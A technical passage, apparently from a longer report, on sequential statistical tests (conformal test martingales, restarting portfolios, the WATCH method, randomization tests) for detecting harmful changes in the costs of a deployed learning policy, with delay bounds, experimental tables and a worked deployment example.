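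A single universal portfolio would still have to compete over the whole record, quiet period included. The remedy is to start another one at every episode. The portfolio that starts at episode $k$ receives a share $\pi_k$ of the initial capital, holds it in cash until then, and afterwards ignores everything that happened before its start. The shares are

$$\pi_k=\ln 2\left(\frac1{\ln(k+1)}-\frac1{\ln(k+2)}\right).$$

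The shares sum to 1 because neighbouring terms cancel. The first portfolio gets 37% of the capital, and 10% remains in reserve after 1,000 episodes.

If the change comes after 4,000 stable episodes, the portfolio that starts right after it has lost nothing but holds only about 1/400,000 of the capital. It must grow 8-million-fold to bring the total to 20 by itself. The best constant bet in this example earns about 29% per episode after the change, so this would take 62 episodes. The measured median delay was 54 episodes, presumably because portfolios that started shortly before the change had lost little and also contributed.

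This works only if the shares shrink slowly. If each share were half the previous one, they would still add up to 1, but the same calculation would give a delay of more than 10,000 episodes.

Keeping track of all these portfolios is expensive. The fast algorithm that Liu and colleagues provide took 43 seconds and 7.8 GiB of memory for 12,000 episodes, and they estimate that a machine with 32 GiB can handle about 20,000. At 100 episodes a day, that is 200 days. An operator can monitor indefinitely by replacing the infinitely many mixes with, say, 21 fixed bets between −1 and 1, and keeping one number for each:

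$$B_t(\eta)=b(\eta,\hat p_t)\,\bigl(B_{t-1}(\eta)+\pi_t\bigr),\qquad B_0(\eta)=0,$$

where $b(\eta,\hat p_t)$ is the payoff of the penalised bet. The average of the 21 numbers plus the reserve is the capital. The coarser choice of bets may cost some speed, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

### One unit of capital or a new unit each time

This update has the same form as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, except that the tester adds a share $\pi_t$ instead of a full unit of money. Starting a portfolio with this share only moves money out of the reserve. As long as nothing changes and the confidence band holds, the total is therefore at most 1 on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

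Shiryaev–Roberts adds a full unit to the pot at each episode, so the pot's expected value keeps growing even in a fair game. It therefore guarantees only a minimum average run length before a false alarm. Shin and colleagues generalize this construction using e-processes, nonnegative records of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. Summing e-processes that start at successive episodes gives an e-detector, whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of episodes so far. This bound alone is enough to give the same guarantee on the average run length.

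Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give both guarantees in one formula for conformal tests with a growing reference. If the process that starts at episode $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the alarm threshold is $c$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\sum_k w_k/c$, and the average run length is at least $c/\max_k w_k$. If every process has weight 1, the first bound is infinite, and so useless, while the second is $c$.

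The stricter guarantee delays detection. With $\alpha=0.01$, the portfolio that starts after 4,000 quiet episodes must grow about 40-million-fold, whereas a full unit needs only 10,000-fold growth to reach a threshold of 10,000. In the running example, this adds a delay of about 32 episodes, or nine more breaches. An operator who accepts one false alarm per 10,000 episodes on average avoids this delay. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* finds an extra delay of the same logarithmic order for a different family of tests.

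### The delay bound

For a calibration set with positive signal strength $s$, Liu and colleagues prove that the expected delay after $T$ quiet episodes is at most

$$\frac{20}{s^2}\ln\frac1\alpha+\left(\frac{40}{s^2}\ln\frac{40}{s^2}+\frac{192}{s^2}\right)+\frac{20}{s^2}\Bigl(\ln(T+3)+2\ln\ln(T+3)\Bigr).$$

The first term accounts for the evidence that the threshold requires. The bracketed terms depend only on the signal strength and are large when the change is hard to detect. The last term arises because the time of the change is unknown, and it is the only term that involves the stable period.

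The bound is useless as a forecast of the delay. In the running example, with $\alpha=0.05$ and $T=4{,}000$, it is about 15,700 episodes, while the measured average was 56. But it correctly describes how the delay grows with the length of the quiet period. When the quiet period grew by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, the measured median delay rose by 3.8 episodes, close to the 3.9 that the best constant bet needs to make up for a starting share smaller by the same factor.

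### Why no monitor can avoid the logarithm

Liu and colleagues also show that every monitor that limits its chance of ever raising a false alarm to $\alpha$ incurs a logarithmic penalty, even if it knows both cost distributions exactly. Divide the episodes from $t$ to $2t$ into $m$ equal windows. The chances of a first false alarm in each window add up to at most $\alpha$, so some window has a chance of at most $\alpha/m$. If the change comes at the start of that window, the monitor can detect it there with reasonable probability only if the new costs supply evidence whose logarithm is roughly $\ln(m/\alpha)$.

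Evidence accumulates at a limited rate, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is the average log-likelihood ratio per episode between the new and old distributions. For some change between episodes $t$ and $2t$, the expected delay is therefore at least

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{4D}\ln\frac t\alpha$$

minus a correction of order $\ln\ln t$. So an operator who promises never to exceed $\alpha$ has to accept a monitor that becomes less sensitive with age. Only a weaker promise, such as one about the average run length, allows a worst-case delay that does not depend on the date of the change.

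Bhattacharyya and Ramdas find that the best possible delay approaches $(\ln T)/D$ for late changes. For a one-standard-deviation rise in normally distributed costs, $D$ is 1/2, so the best possible delay grows by about two episodes each time the quiet period is multiplied by $e$. The restarting portfolio's delay grows by 3.8 episodes, partly because it incurs the penalty and partly because its straight-line bets do not use all the information in the costs.

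Their own method reaches the limit in theory. It uses a histogram of recent p-values to reorder the ranks so that those that have become common count as high, then bets on high ranks, with restarts. Their simulations, however, use a simpler version with a bet fixed in advance. Restarting made this version detect changes up to about 350 times faster, but the fixed bet typically loses 65% of the capital in each quiet episode, so few testers would use it without restarts.

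### Measured delays

Liu and colleagues tested the running example on synthetic data, with 1,000 normally distributed calibration values followed by a rise of one standard deviation. They also tested larger jumps and, with 2,000 calibration values, a mean that keeps rising. They ran each setting 100 times with a threshold of 20. The table gives the median delay for a change at the start and for one after 4,000 observations without a change.

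| Change in the mean (standard deviations) | New method, at start | Penalised bet, at start | Growing reference, at start | New method, after 4,000 | Penalised bet, after 4,000 | Growing reference, after 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 1 | 22 | 24 | 31 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Jump of 1.5 | 14 | 13 | 21 | 36 | 150 | 168 |
| Jump of 2 | 12 | 11 | 17 | 30 | 122 | 141 |
| Rise of 0.015 per observation | 65 | 64 | 67 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
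| Rise of 0.03 per observation | 41 | 43 | 47 | 60 | 142 | 161 |
| Rise of 0.05 per observation | 31 | 33 | 38 | 47 | 126 | 146 |

For immediate changes, the new method offers almost no advantage over the penalised bet. After 4,000 observations without a change, it detects jumps about four times faster. It detects 90% of one-standard-deviation jumps within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the penalised bet. In the running example, cutting the delay from 216 episodes to 54 reduces the number of extra breaches of the cost bound from about 63 to about 16. Across 1,100 streams of 4,500 observations without a change, the new method raised two false alarms and the penalised bet raised three.

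For gradual drift, the new method is 2.0 to 2.7 times faster after the long quiet period. With the slowest drift, it raises the alarm when the mean has risen by 1.3 standard deviations and about half of all episodes would exceed the running example's bound. The penalised bet raises its alarm at 2.7 standard deviations, when more than nine in ten would exceed it. When the same drift starts at the beginning of the stream, the new method detects it after 65 observations, compared with 76 for the best constant bet chosen in hindsight. That constant bet suits the large shifts late in the stream but is too aggressive early on.

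Even the slowest of these drifts moves the mean by one standard deviation in only 67 observations. If a policy took 10,000 episodes to drift that far, a constant penalised bet with 1,000 calibration episodes would not begin to profit on average until about episode 1,400. The experiments do not cover such slow drift.

Liu and colleagues ran the monitor on up to 8,000 clean images before introducing corrupted ones from ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images, the median detection delay was 51 images for the new method and 245 for the penalised bet. Within 100 corrupted images, the new method had detected 82% of the changes and the two older methods had detected none. The penalised bet can be faster when the change comes early. After 125 clean images, it needed 28 corrupted images to detect the change, and the new method needed 33.

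With only 100 reference images, the choice is less clear. After 8,000 clean images, the new method had a median delay of 115 images, compared with 251 for the growing reference. However, it failed to detect 8% of the changes within 2,000 images, while the growing reference detected them all. The growing reference was also much faster on the subtle digital corruptions, at 384 images against 1,065. By then it had added thousands of clean images to its comparison set, while the new method still had its original 100 and a wide confidence band. An operator with few calibration episodes and a long stable period may therefore do better with a growing reference, ideally combined with restarts.

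### When the policy keeps updating

The delay bound assumes that all costs after the change come independently from one new distribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly cover gradual or recurring changes, and a learning policy produces both. The false-alarm guarantee does not depend on this assumption, because it concerns only the case in which nothing changes. Shin and colleagues make the same point about e-detectors, whose guarantee on average run length would hold even if an adversary chose the time of the change and the later data in response to everything seen so far.

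*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), which examines models that monitor themselves while adapting to new data, notes that an average-run-length bound covers the first alarm but not the number of alarms after a restart.

Frequent updates can also replace a harmful version before the monitor has enough evidence to raise an alarm. At 100 episodes a day and one update every five hours, each policy version runs for about 21 episodes, so a median detection delay of 54 episodes spans more than two versions. If the next update repairs the damage, the monitor will usually miss the harmful version. If the next update makes things worse, the alarm will come sooner, but the operator cannot tell from the capital alone which version to withdraw.

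With a fixed reference, the monitor also compares every version with the original policy. Suppose the policy improves for months, its mean cost falls by one standard deviation, and a bad update then raises the cost back to its old level. The new costs resemble the calibration costs again, so the monitor is unlikely to raise an alarm. The original cost bound is still valid, but an operator who relies on the better performance needs a second monitor, calibrated on episodes from the improved policy.

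## Testing for more than a known policy change: the WATCH method

An operator who updates a policy already expects the new episodes to differ from the old ones. If a conformal test martingale then reaches its threshold, the alarm may only confirm that the update had an effect. A more useful test would detect changes that the update does not explain.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) raise the similar objection that conformal test martingales respond to any departure from independent, identically distributed data, even a harmless one. They simulated a classifier while the share of one class slowly drifted. The martingales behaved much the same whether the drift barely affected accuracy or caused many more errors.

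In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) answer both objections by changing the hypothesis being tested. The tester specifies an acceptable change and tests for any other change.

### Weighted p-values

An ordinary conformal p-value counts every earlier episode equally, because under exchangeability each observed cost is equally likely to have come last. If the operator expects a particular change, some costs are more likely than others to have come last, and the p-value can take this into account:

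$$P_t=\sum_{i\le t}\tilde w_i\left[\mathbf 1\{C_i<C_t\}+U_t\,\mathbf 1\{C_i=C_t\}\right].$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ is the probability that observation $i$ came last, given all the observed values but not their order. The weights add up to 1. If they are correct, $P_t$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and if they are all equal, $P_t$ is the ordinary p-value.

The simplest case is covariate shift, where the inputs change, such as the weather or the time of day, but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. For the first episode after the change, each weight is proportional to the density ratio, which is how common the input is now divided by how common it was before.

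Suppose a delivery robot used to run 80% of its episodes by day and 20% at night, and a new schedule makes the split even. The density ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for day and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for night. Take four calibration costs of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, a new cost of 1.1 and a random number of 0.3, which give an ordinary p-value of 0.66. If the first three costs came from day episodes and the other two from night episodes, the weighted p-value is

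$$\frac{3\times0.625+0.3\times2.5}{3\times0.625+2\times2.5}=0.38.$$

The new cost is high for a typical old episode but not for a night episode, so it no longer counts as evidence of a change.

A weighted conformal test martingale bets on these p-values in the usual way. Its null hypothesis is that the inputs have changed exactly as the density ratio describes and that outcomes given inputs have not changed. An alarm is evidence that at least one part of this hypothesis is false, but the absence of an alarm does not confirm either part, as *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes for a related test on a single batch of data. For example, if costs rise in rain and fall in dry weather by amounts that leave their overall distribution the same, a test on costs alone cannot detect the change.

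### Two monitors and their joint pattern

WATCH estimates the density ratio from the inputs, so it does not have to be known in advance. It starts with an ordinary martingale on prediction errors and runs a second one on the inputs alone, scoring each input by its distance from its nearest neighbour. When the second martingale crosses a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from calibration inputs and converts the classifier's probabilities into density ratios. If the two groups are the same size, an input with a 75% predicted probability of being recent gets a ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The first martingale then switches to weighted p-values, and the prediction intervals use the same weights. WATCH continues to train the classifier as new inputs arrive.

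Prinster, Han and colleagues read the two monitors together:

| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | An input shift that the weights can correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | An input shift too extreme to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | A change in outcomes given inputs |

Weights cannot correct an extreme shift because the calibration set contains too few comparable cases. Suppose an input has become 200 times as common, while 1,000 calibration inputs have an average weight of 1. A new observation with that input has 200/1,200, or 17%, of the total weight. A 90% prediction interval is then infinitely wide, because the calibration errors have only 83% of the weight. In this situation, WATCH replaces the random number in the p-value with the value that gives the strongest evidence of a shift. The p-values are deliberately no longer uniform, so that an alarm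 comes sooner when the intervals have become useless.

Both monitors can also raise alarms for other reasons. In one simulation, a logistic regression classifier could not separate the old inputs from the new ones, so its weights were wrong and the weighted monitor raised an alarm. When a neural network learned adequate weights for the same data, the weighted monitor raised no alarm. Inputs and outcomes can also change at the same time. If a policy update sends cars to a new district in the same week that their brakes start to wear, both monitors may raise alarms, and a reader using the table would wrongly attribute both alarms to the new district alone.

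### A harmless shift and a harmful one

The main test of harmless shifts uses the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, with about 33,000 records and 107 features. Prinster, Han and colleagues used a third of the records to train a neural network and another third for calibration. From the rest they drew streams of 3,000 records, and after the 500th record they favoured younger, better-educated patients. These patients were easier to predict, so the ordinary 90% intervals covered more than 90% of outcomes after the shift. The ordinary martingale and its Shiryaev–Roberts version still raised an alarm, but the weighted martingale did not. The weighted intervals became narrower and still covered about 90% of outcomes. These results are averages over 200 random splits.

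In tests on small photographs, the ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm when slightly brightened images made up less than half of the stream, but the weighted one did not. Both martingales raised an alarm when severely brightened images made up 70% of the stream.

To measure detection speed, Prinster, Han and colleagues altered the outcomes for certain inputs, which made the intervals miss more often. They compared the martingales with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks harm directly by comparing average losses. It computes an upper confidence bound on the old average loss from a separate sample and updates a lower confidence bound on the current average loss after each new observation. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If each bound fails with probability at most $\delta/2$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm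 is at most $\delta$. In this comparison, the loss was 1 when an outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise, and the tolerance was zero.

The table shows the mean delay, in observations, over 200 runs. The first three columns are for methods with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two are for restarting versions with an average run length of 20,000.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Direct tracking | Weighted, restarting | Direct tracking, restarting |
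|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 | 102.1 | 111.3 |
| Bike sharing | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 | 155.6 | 154.3 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 | 142.8 | 192.9 |

With the fixed false-alarm limit, the martingales detected changes three to five times as fast as direct tracking. Weighting made almost no difference to speed, so its benefit is avoiding needless alarms. With restarts, most of the difference in speed between the martingales and direct tracking disappeared, and on the bike-sharing data the two methods were equally fast.

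Direct tracking is slower partly because it records only whether each outcome fell outside its interval, while a p-value uses the full ranking of the errors. It also has to allow for uncertainty in both averages. But this comparison included only harmful shifts. On the harmless medical shift, there would have been no reason for a direct tracker to raise an alarm, and an operator could have used it without estimating density ratios.

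Podkopaev and Ramdas reached the opposite conclusion about speed. In their simulations, conformal test martingales missed many sudden, harmful shifts that direct tracking caught. But those martingales had at most 100 observations from before the shift, compared with 1,000 for the direct tracker and thousands of calibration records in the WATCH experiments. When the reference set grows with each new observation, having so few from before the shift limits how much evidence the martingale can ever accumulate.

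Direct tracking can also be slow to detect a late change. When the data drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average loss since monitoring began. Suppose the breach rate in the running example jumps from 10% to 39% after 4,000 episodes, and the operator tolerates a rise of five percentage points. The running average does not pass 15% until about 830 episodes later, even ignoring sampling error. The restarting version avoids this delay by starting a new test at every observation, but it guarantees only an average run length. Both versions also assume independent observations, whereas each episode of a learning policy can depend on earlier ones.

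### When the order of past episodes matters

None of the monitored predictors learned from the data stream. A policy that does can violate a condition that was missing from the original theory. The first four versions of *WATCH* stated that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution if the weights are correct. Prinster, Han and colleagues corrected this in the fifth version, after using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The theorem also requires what they call bag sufficiency, which means that each observation may depend on the values of the earlier observations but not on their order.

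They prove that the condition is necessary with an example of three observations. Each cost is 0 or 1, and the first two are fair coin tosses. If they differ, the third cost repeats the second. If they are equal, the third is another fair coin toss. The possible sequences give these p-values:

| Costs | Probability | Range of second p-value | Range of third p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
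| 0, 0, 1 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 2/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

For example, two zeros and a one can arise as 0, 0, 1 with probability 1/8 or as 1, 0, 0 with probability 1/4. Given these values, the one came last with probability 1/3, which is its weight. If it came last, the third p-value is uniform over the top third of [0, 1].

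Averaged over all six sequences, each p-value is exactly uniform, but the second helps to predict the third. If the second is above 1/2, the probability of the sequence 0, 1, 1 rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the third p-value averages 7/12 instead of 1/2. A tester who then bets $0.5+p$ makes an average profit of 8.3%, even though the null hypothesis is true and the weights are exact. The Simple Jumper shifts its money towards this bet after a high p-value. The game is no longer fair, so Ville's inequality does not limit false alarms.

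This correction doesn't affect the experiments in *WATCH*, because their null hypothesis makes the observations independent. For a learning policy, whether the condition holds depends on the learning rule. Suppose a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among a few actions, uses only the number of times it has tried each action and the average loss of each. The order of its experience then doesn't matter, but the counts and averages must include the calibration episodes. If the algorithm learns only from new episodes, it treats them differently from the old ones, and the condition fails.

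A neural network trained by successive gradient steps generally violates the condition, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Training on a crash and then a safe episode usually gives a different network than training on them in the reverse order. A learner that discards its oldest episodes has the same problem.

An operator can avoid this problem by training on some episodes and monitoring others. Suppose each car in a fleet is randomly assigned to a training group or a monitoring group, and both groups always run the latest policy. Given the training data, the sequence of policy versions is fixed, so the order of the monitored costs cannot influence the next version, however the network learns. This works only if the two groups do not affect each other's environment and training does not use the calibration episodes. If the groups are the same size, the monitor needs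 twice as many days to collect the same number of episodes.

### Weights from action probabilities

An operator usually doesn't need a classifier to estimate the effect of a policy update. Suppose each episode consists of a context, one action and a cost. The update changes only the probability of each action in each context. If the environment stays the same, everything else cancels, and the density ratio is

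$$w(\text{context},\text{action})=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{action}\mid\text{context})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{action}\mid\text{context})}.$$

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cancellation for systems that choose which experiment to run next. With these weights, the null hypothesis is that neither the distribution of contexts nor the distribution of costs for a given action and context has changed. A second, ordinary martingale on the contexts alone can help to show which has changed. If only the weighted martingale raises an alarm, the cost distribution is more likely to have changed, provided the operator has recorded the action probabilities correctly.

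This test has a serious limitation for safety, because it treats any harm that results from the policy's own choices as expected. Suppose a delivery robot breaches its cost bound on 5% of roundabout routes and 30% of direct ones. The old policy takes the direct route 20% of the time, so its breach rate is 10%. The new policy takes it 80% of the time, which raises the breach rate to 25%. The weights, 4 for direct routes and 0.25 for roundabout ones, account for the whole increase, so the weighted p-values stay uniform and any alarm would be a false one.

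So a weighted monitor cannot replace checking whether the breach rate is acceptable. The same weights can help with that check, because the weighted average of the old breaches gives the 25% estimate before the new policy runs. Tracking breaches directly can then show the actual rate. If a worn brake later raises breaches on direct routes from 30% to 50%, the weighted monitor can detect that increase, because the policy update does not explain it.

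Uneven weights also reduce the information in the calibration set. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is a common measure of this. In the robot example, 1,000 calibration episodes are equivalent to about 308 equally weighted ones.

The loss is far greater in long episodes because the ratios of the individual steps multiply. Suppose an episode has 200 steps with two equally likely actions at each, and the update changes their probabilities to 55% and 45%. The effective sample size is about 137 out of 1,000. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, a handful of calibration episodes would carry nearly all the weight, and the test would be useless. The test also fails if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, because there is nothing to compare them with.

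### The cost of exact weights

After adaptation begins, WATCH stops adding new observations to its calibration set, which makes the later p-values dependent. Prinster, Han and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem directly covers only the first of these p-values. Drawing a completely new calibration set for every observation would restore independence but use up data quickly. Otherwise, the false-alarm guarantee requires the calibration scores to match the true distribution exactly, which would take infinitely many scores.

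Unequal weights can bring false alarms sooner. At a threshold of 100, a tester who exploits the sampling error in 1,000 equally weighted frozen episodes typically raises a false alarm after about 9,000 new episodes. With the robot's effective sample size of 308, the wait would fall to roughly 2,800 episodes. The medical experiment had about 11,000 calibration records and 2,500 observations after the shift, so it was probably too short to reveal these false alarms.

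A sliding window of the most recent episodes does not solve the problem either, because it makes neighbouring p-values dependent, as *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) notes.

A growing reference can avoid the dependence but needs more complicated weights, because several episodes come from the new policy. To find the probability that a given episode came last, the operator has to sum over every way of assigning the observed episodes to the old and new policies. With 1,000 calibration episodes and ten new ones, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ ways. Prinster, Han and colleagues avoid this sum with an approximation, which leads to the frozen calibration set.

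For a single update to a policy that then stays fixed, a standard recursion gives the exact answer cheaply. Let $w_i$ be the density ratio of episode $i$, and let $k$ be the number of episodes since the update, including the latest. Then

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i\,e_{k-1}(w_{-i})}{k\,e_k(w)},$$

where $e_k(w)$ is the sum, over every possible choice of $k$ episodes, of the product of their ratios, and $w_{-i}$ leaves out episode $i$. Each choice either includes the last episode in the list or does not, so

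$$e_k(w_1,\dots,w_N)=e_k(w_1,\dots,w_{N-1})+w_N\,e_{k-1}(w_1,\dots,w_{N-1}).$$

The operator can build up the sum one episode at a time, which takes about 10,000 multiplications in this example, and can compute the sums that leave out one episode in a similar way. If the action probabilities are known and the episodes are independent, the p-values are then exactly independent under the null hypothesis. The growing reference still dilutes the evidence over time.

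Several updates make the calculation harder because, even if the training data are separate, the recursion has to track how many episodes it has assigned to each version. With 21 episodes per version, there are about 10,600 combinations of counts for three versions and about 27 trillion for ten.

If the policy learns from the monitored episodes themselves, reordering them also changes the policies it would have produced. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues find that, for a general distribution, the number of terms grows as the factorial of the number of observations. If the learner ignores order, the number falls to $(n+1)(n+2)\cdots(n+t)$ after $t$ steps, which is about a billion for 1,000 calibration episodes and three steps. They therefore keep only the terms for the last few steps. Keeping the last three maintained the intended coverage over ten rounds of simulated protein design and 70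 rounds of active learning, in which a model chooses its own training examples. These experiments checked individual prediction intervals, but a martingale also requires independent p-values.

### Tests for any learning rule

Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, avoid the order condition by testing a completed record instead of betting as it grows. Their test asks whether the outcome of a given action in a given context changes over time. An operator could apply it as follows:

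1. Choose a statistic, such as the mean cost of the later episodes minus that of the earlier ones.
2. Create many randomly shuffled copies of the record.
3. Weight the original and each copy by the probability that the learning algorithm would have chosen those actions in that order.
4. Add up the weights of all the records, including the original, whose statistic is at least as high as the original's.

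The total is a valid p-value for any learning rule, as long as the operator knows the rule and can compute its action probabilities. This includes networks trained by gradient steps, because the weight of each copy accounts for its order. If the shuffling favours some orders over others, the weights need a further correction.

Computing the weights is difficult because the operator has to replay the whole training process on every shuffled copy. The guarantee also covers only one test. An operator who wants 52 weekly tests with a total false-alarm chance of 1% could allow each about 0.02%. Even with equal weights, a p-value that low requires about 5,200 copies every week, each needing its own training run. That much training is feasible for a small bandit algorithm but not for a large network.

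If there are only a few kinds of context and action, an operator can instead compare each episode with earlier ones of the same kind. Vovk (2020) introduced this comparison for classification in *Testing for concept shift online*. He ranked each of 9,298 images of handwritten digits only among images of the same digit, so a change in how often each digit occurred could not cause an alarm. The capital still reached about $10^{55}$, which is strong evidence that the appearance of the digits had changed.

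A learning policy complicates testing because it uses earlier costs to choose its next action. Suppose two actions have the same cost distribution, and the policy tries each once and then repeats whichever had the lower cost. The repeated action's first cost was the lower of two, so its second cost is higher than its first with probability 2/3. A tester who combined all the p-values in one account could profit from this even though the cost distributions had not changed.

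Keeping a separate account for each kind of episode solves the problem. If the costs of episodes of the same kind are independent and keep the same distribution, the policy can influence only whether and when the next bet in each account takes place. Neither influence can raise the chance of a false alarm above the usual limit. With ten kinds of episode and a total false-alarm limit of 1%, each account needs a threshold of 1,000.

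This method needs no action probabilities and works with any learning rule. But each kind must specify the context as well as the action. If the operator treats all direct routes as one kind and the new policy starts taking them mainly at night, their costs can rise and cause a false alarm even though the environment has not changed. Narrower kinds prevent this, but each account then receives fewer episodes and takes longer to detect a real change.

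## A worked deployment: from policy update to alarm

Suppose the operator in the running example runs 100 episodes a day and installs the harmful update overnight. From the next episode on, the mean cost is one standard deviation higher, and 39% of episodes breach the bound instead of 10%. The operator starts a new test at the moment of the update, with a capital of 1 and an alarm threshold of 100. All figures in this example are calculated, not measured.

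### How long the alarm takes

Bets multiply, so the logarithm of the capital is a sum with one term per episode. If the average term after the update is $g$, the sum reaches $\ln c$ after about

$$N\approx\frac{\ln c}{g}$$

episodes. If the capital has already shrunk to $S$ before the update, $\ln(c/S)$ replaces $\ln c$.

No bet can make $g$ larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is $\mu^2/2$ for normally distributed costs whose mean rises by $\mu$ standard deviations. A tester who knew both distributions would therefore need about 9 episodes to detect a rise of one standard deviation, and about 230 to detect a rise of 0.2. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that for an operator who instead accepts one false alarm per $\gamma$ episodes on average, the best possible delay approaches $(\ln\gamma)/D$ as $\gamma$ grows, which gives 18 episodes for $\gamma=10{,}000$ in the running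 example.

The table compares the ideal bet with the Simple Jumper's straight-line bet on high costs, which increases capital by about 24% per episode. "Typical capital" is the capital after average luck.

| Episodes since the update | Breaches expected from the old policy | Breaches expected from the new policy | Typical capital, straight-line bet | Typical capital, ideal bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
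| 5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 9 | 150 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 25 | 1,800 |
| 22 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 113 | 60,000 |

The straight-line bet raises the alarm on the first day, after about 22 episodes. The full Simple Jumper takes about 27, because it starts with only a third of its capital bet on high costs. Chance has a large effect on delays this short. Even the ideal tester's delay, which averages nine or ten episodes, has a standard deviation of about six.

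### Breaches before the alarm

The harm from a delay is roughly its length times the excess breach rate, which is 0.289 per episode here. Liu and colleagues measured median delays for the penalised bet of 24 episodes when the change was immediate and 216 when it followed a long quiet period, which correspond to about 7 and 62 extra breaches. At their low threshold of 20, the ideal tester would need about 6 episodes and allow fewer than two extra breaches. Most of the harm after a long quiet period therefore comes from the test's slow reaction, and very little from limited information in the data.

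One might expect small changes to matter less, since each episode is only slightly more dangerous. But small changes also take much longer to detect, and the delay wins:

| Rise in mean cost (standard deviations) | Breach rate | Ideal delay at threshold 100 | Extra breaches before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 21.7% | 37 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 14.0% | 230 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 920 | 17 |

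Halving the rise roughly halves the excess breach rate but quadruples the delay, so the total harm about doubles. An operator who tests only against large failures will underestimate how many breaches a monitor lets through.

### Yes-or-no violations

Many safety records contain only whether a violation occurred. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that reducing an observation to a simpler score can never increase the divergence, and preserves all of it only if the score still determines how much more likely the observation is under the new distribution than under the old. In the running example, the ranks of the full costs preserve all of the divergence, apart from the error of a finite calibration set. Recording only whether a cost exceeded the bound reduces the divergence from 0.50 to 0.29 and raises the ideal delay from 9 episodes to 16.

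Rare violations are much harder. If their rate rises from 1% to 3%, a tester who knows both rates triples the capital at each violation and loses 2% at each safe episode. The divergence is

$$0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.01}+0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.99}\approx0.0132,$$

so the alarm takes about 350 episodes at a threshold of 100. By then the operator should expect 10.5 violations instead of 3.5.

Making violations rarer doesn't reduce the number of extra violations that occur before the alarm. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the ideal delay is about 3,500 episodes, and again about seven extra violations occur first. That may be tolerable if the violations are scratches, but not if they are serious injuries. For severe violations, an operator needs a cost that also counts near misses, because the violations alone are too infrequent to trigger an alarm in time.

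Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, compared conformal tests with benchmarks that use the true rates and the time of the change. He studied the change that Ramdas and colleagues had simulated, in which the chance of a one rises from 10% to 40% halfway through 10,000 observations. The benchmarks divide the probability of the whole record under the true change by its probability under a single constant rate. Over a million simulations, their median final value was close to $10^{275}$. A conformal test with bets tailored to the known change reached a median of $10^{269}$, or 98% of the benchmark on the logarithmic scale.

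Without that knowledge, the choice of bets mattered far more. On one simulated record, where the benchmarks ended near $10^{269}$, the Simple Jumper reached about $10^{94}$. A better strategy, which Vovk calls Sleeper/Drifter, reached about $10^{257}$. It starts with all its money idle and gradually moves the money into accounts, each designed for a different start date, old rate and new rate. In an account designed for a rise from 10% to 40%, a violation just after the change multiplies the balance by 4, and a safe episode multiplies it by 2/3. The account reduces its stakes as violations accumulate in the growing reference.

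These final values mostly reflect evidence that accumulated long after any sensible alarm, but the ranking by early growth rate is the same. The tailored bet reaches a threshold of 100 about 15 episodes after this change, while the Simple Jumper's bet on high costs takes about 50. With only 100 observations before the change, the Simple Jumper did better relative to the others, and dilution eventually made all the tests lose evidence.

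The accounts must also suit the expected violation rates. Vovk's accounts assume rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. None of them would make money just after a rise from 1% to 3%, because even the mildest bet stakes too much on a small excess of high p-values. An operator whose violations are rare needs accounts with much more closely spaced rates near zero.

Violations can also start to come in runs while their overall rate stays the same. *Conformal testing* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2021) simulated records of zeros and ones in which each entry repeated the previous one with probability 0.6 or 0.9, so half the entries were still ones. The Simple Jumper did poorly, while a test tailored to this dependence came very close to the benchmarks. A robot whose faults persist from one episode to the next could produce such a record, and a test that detects only higher costs would probably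 miss the runs.

### Betting only on harm

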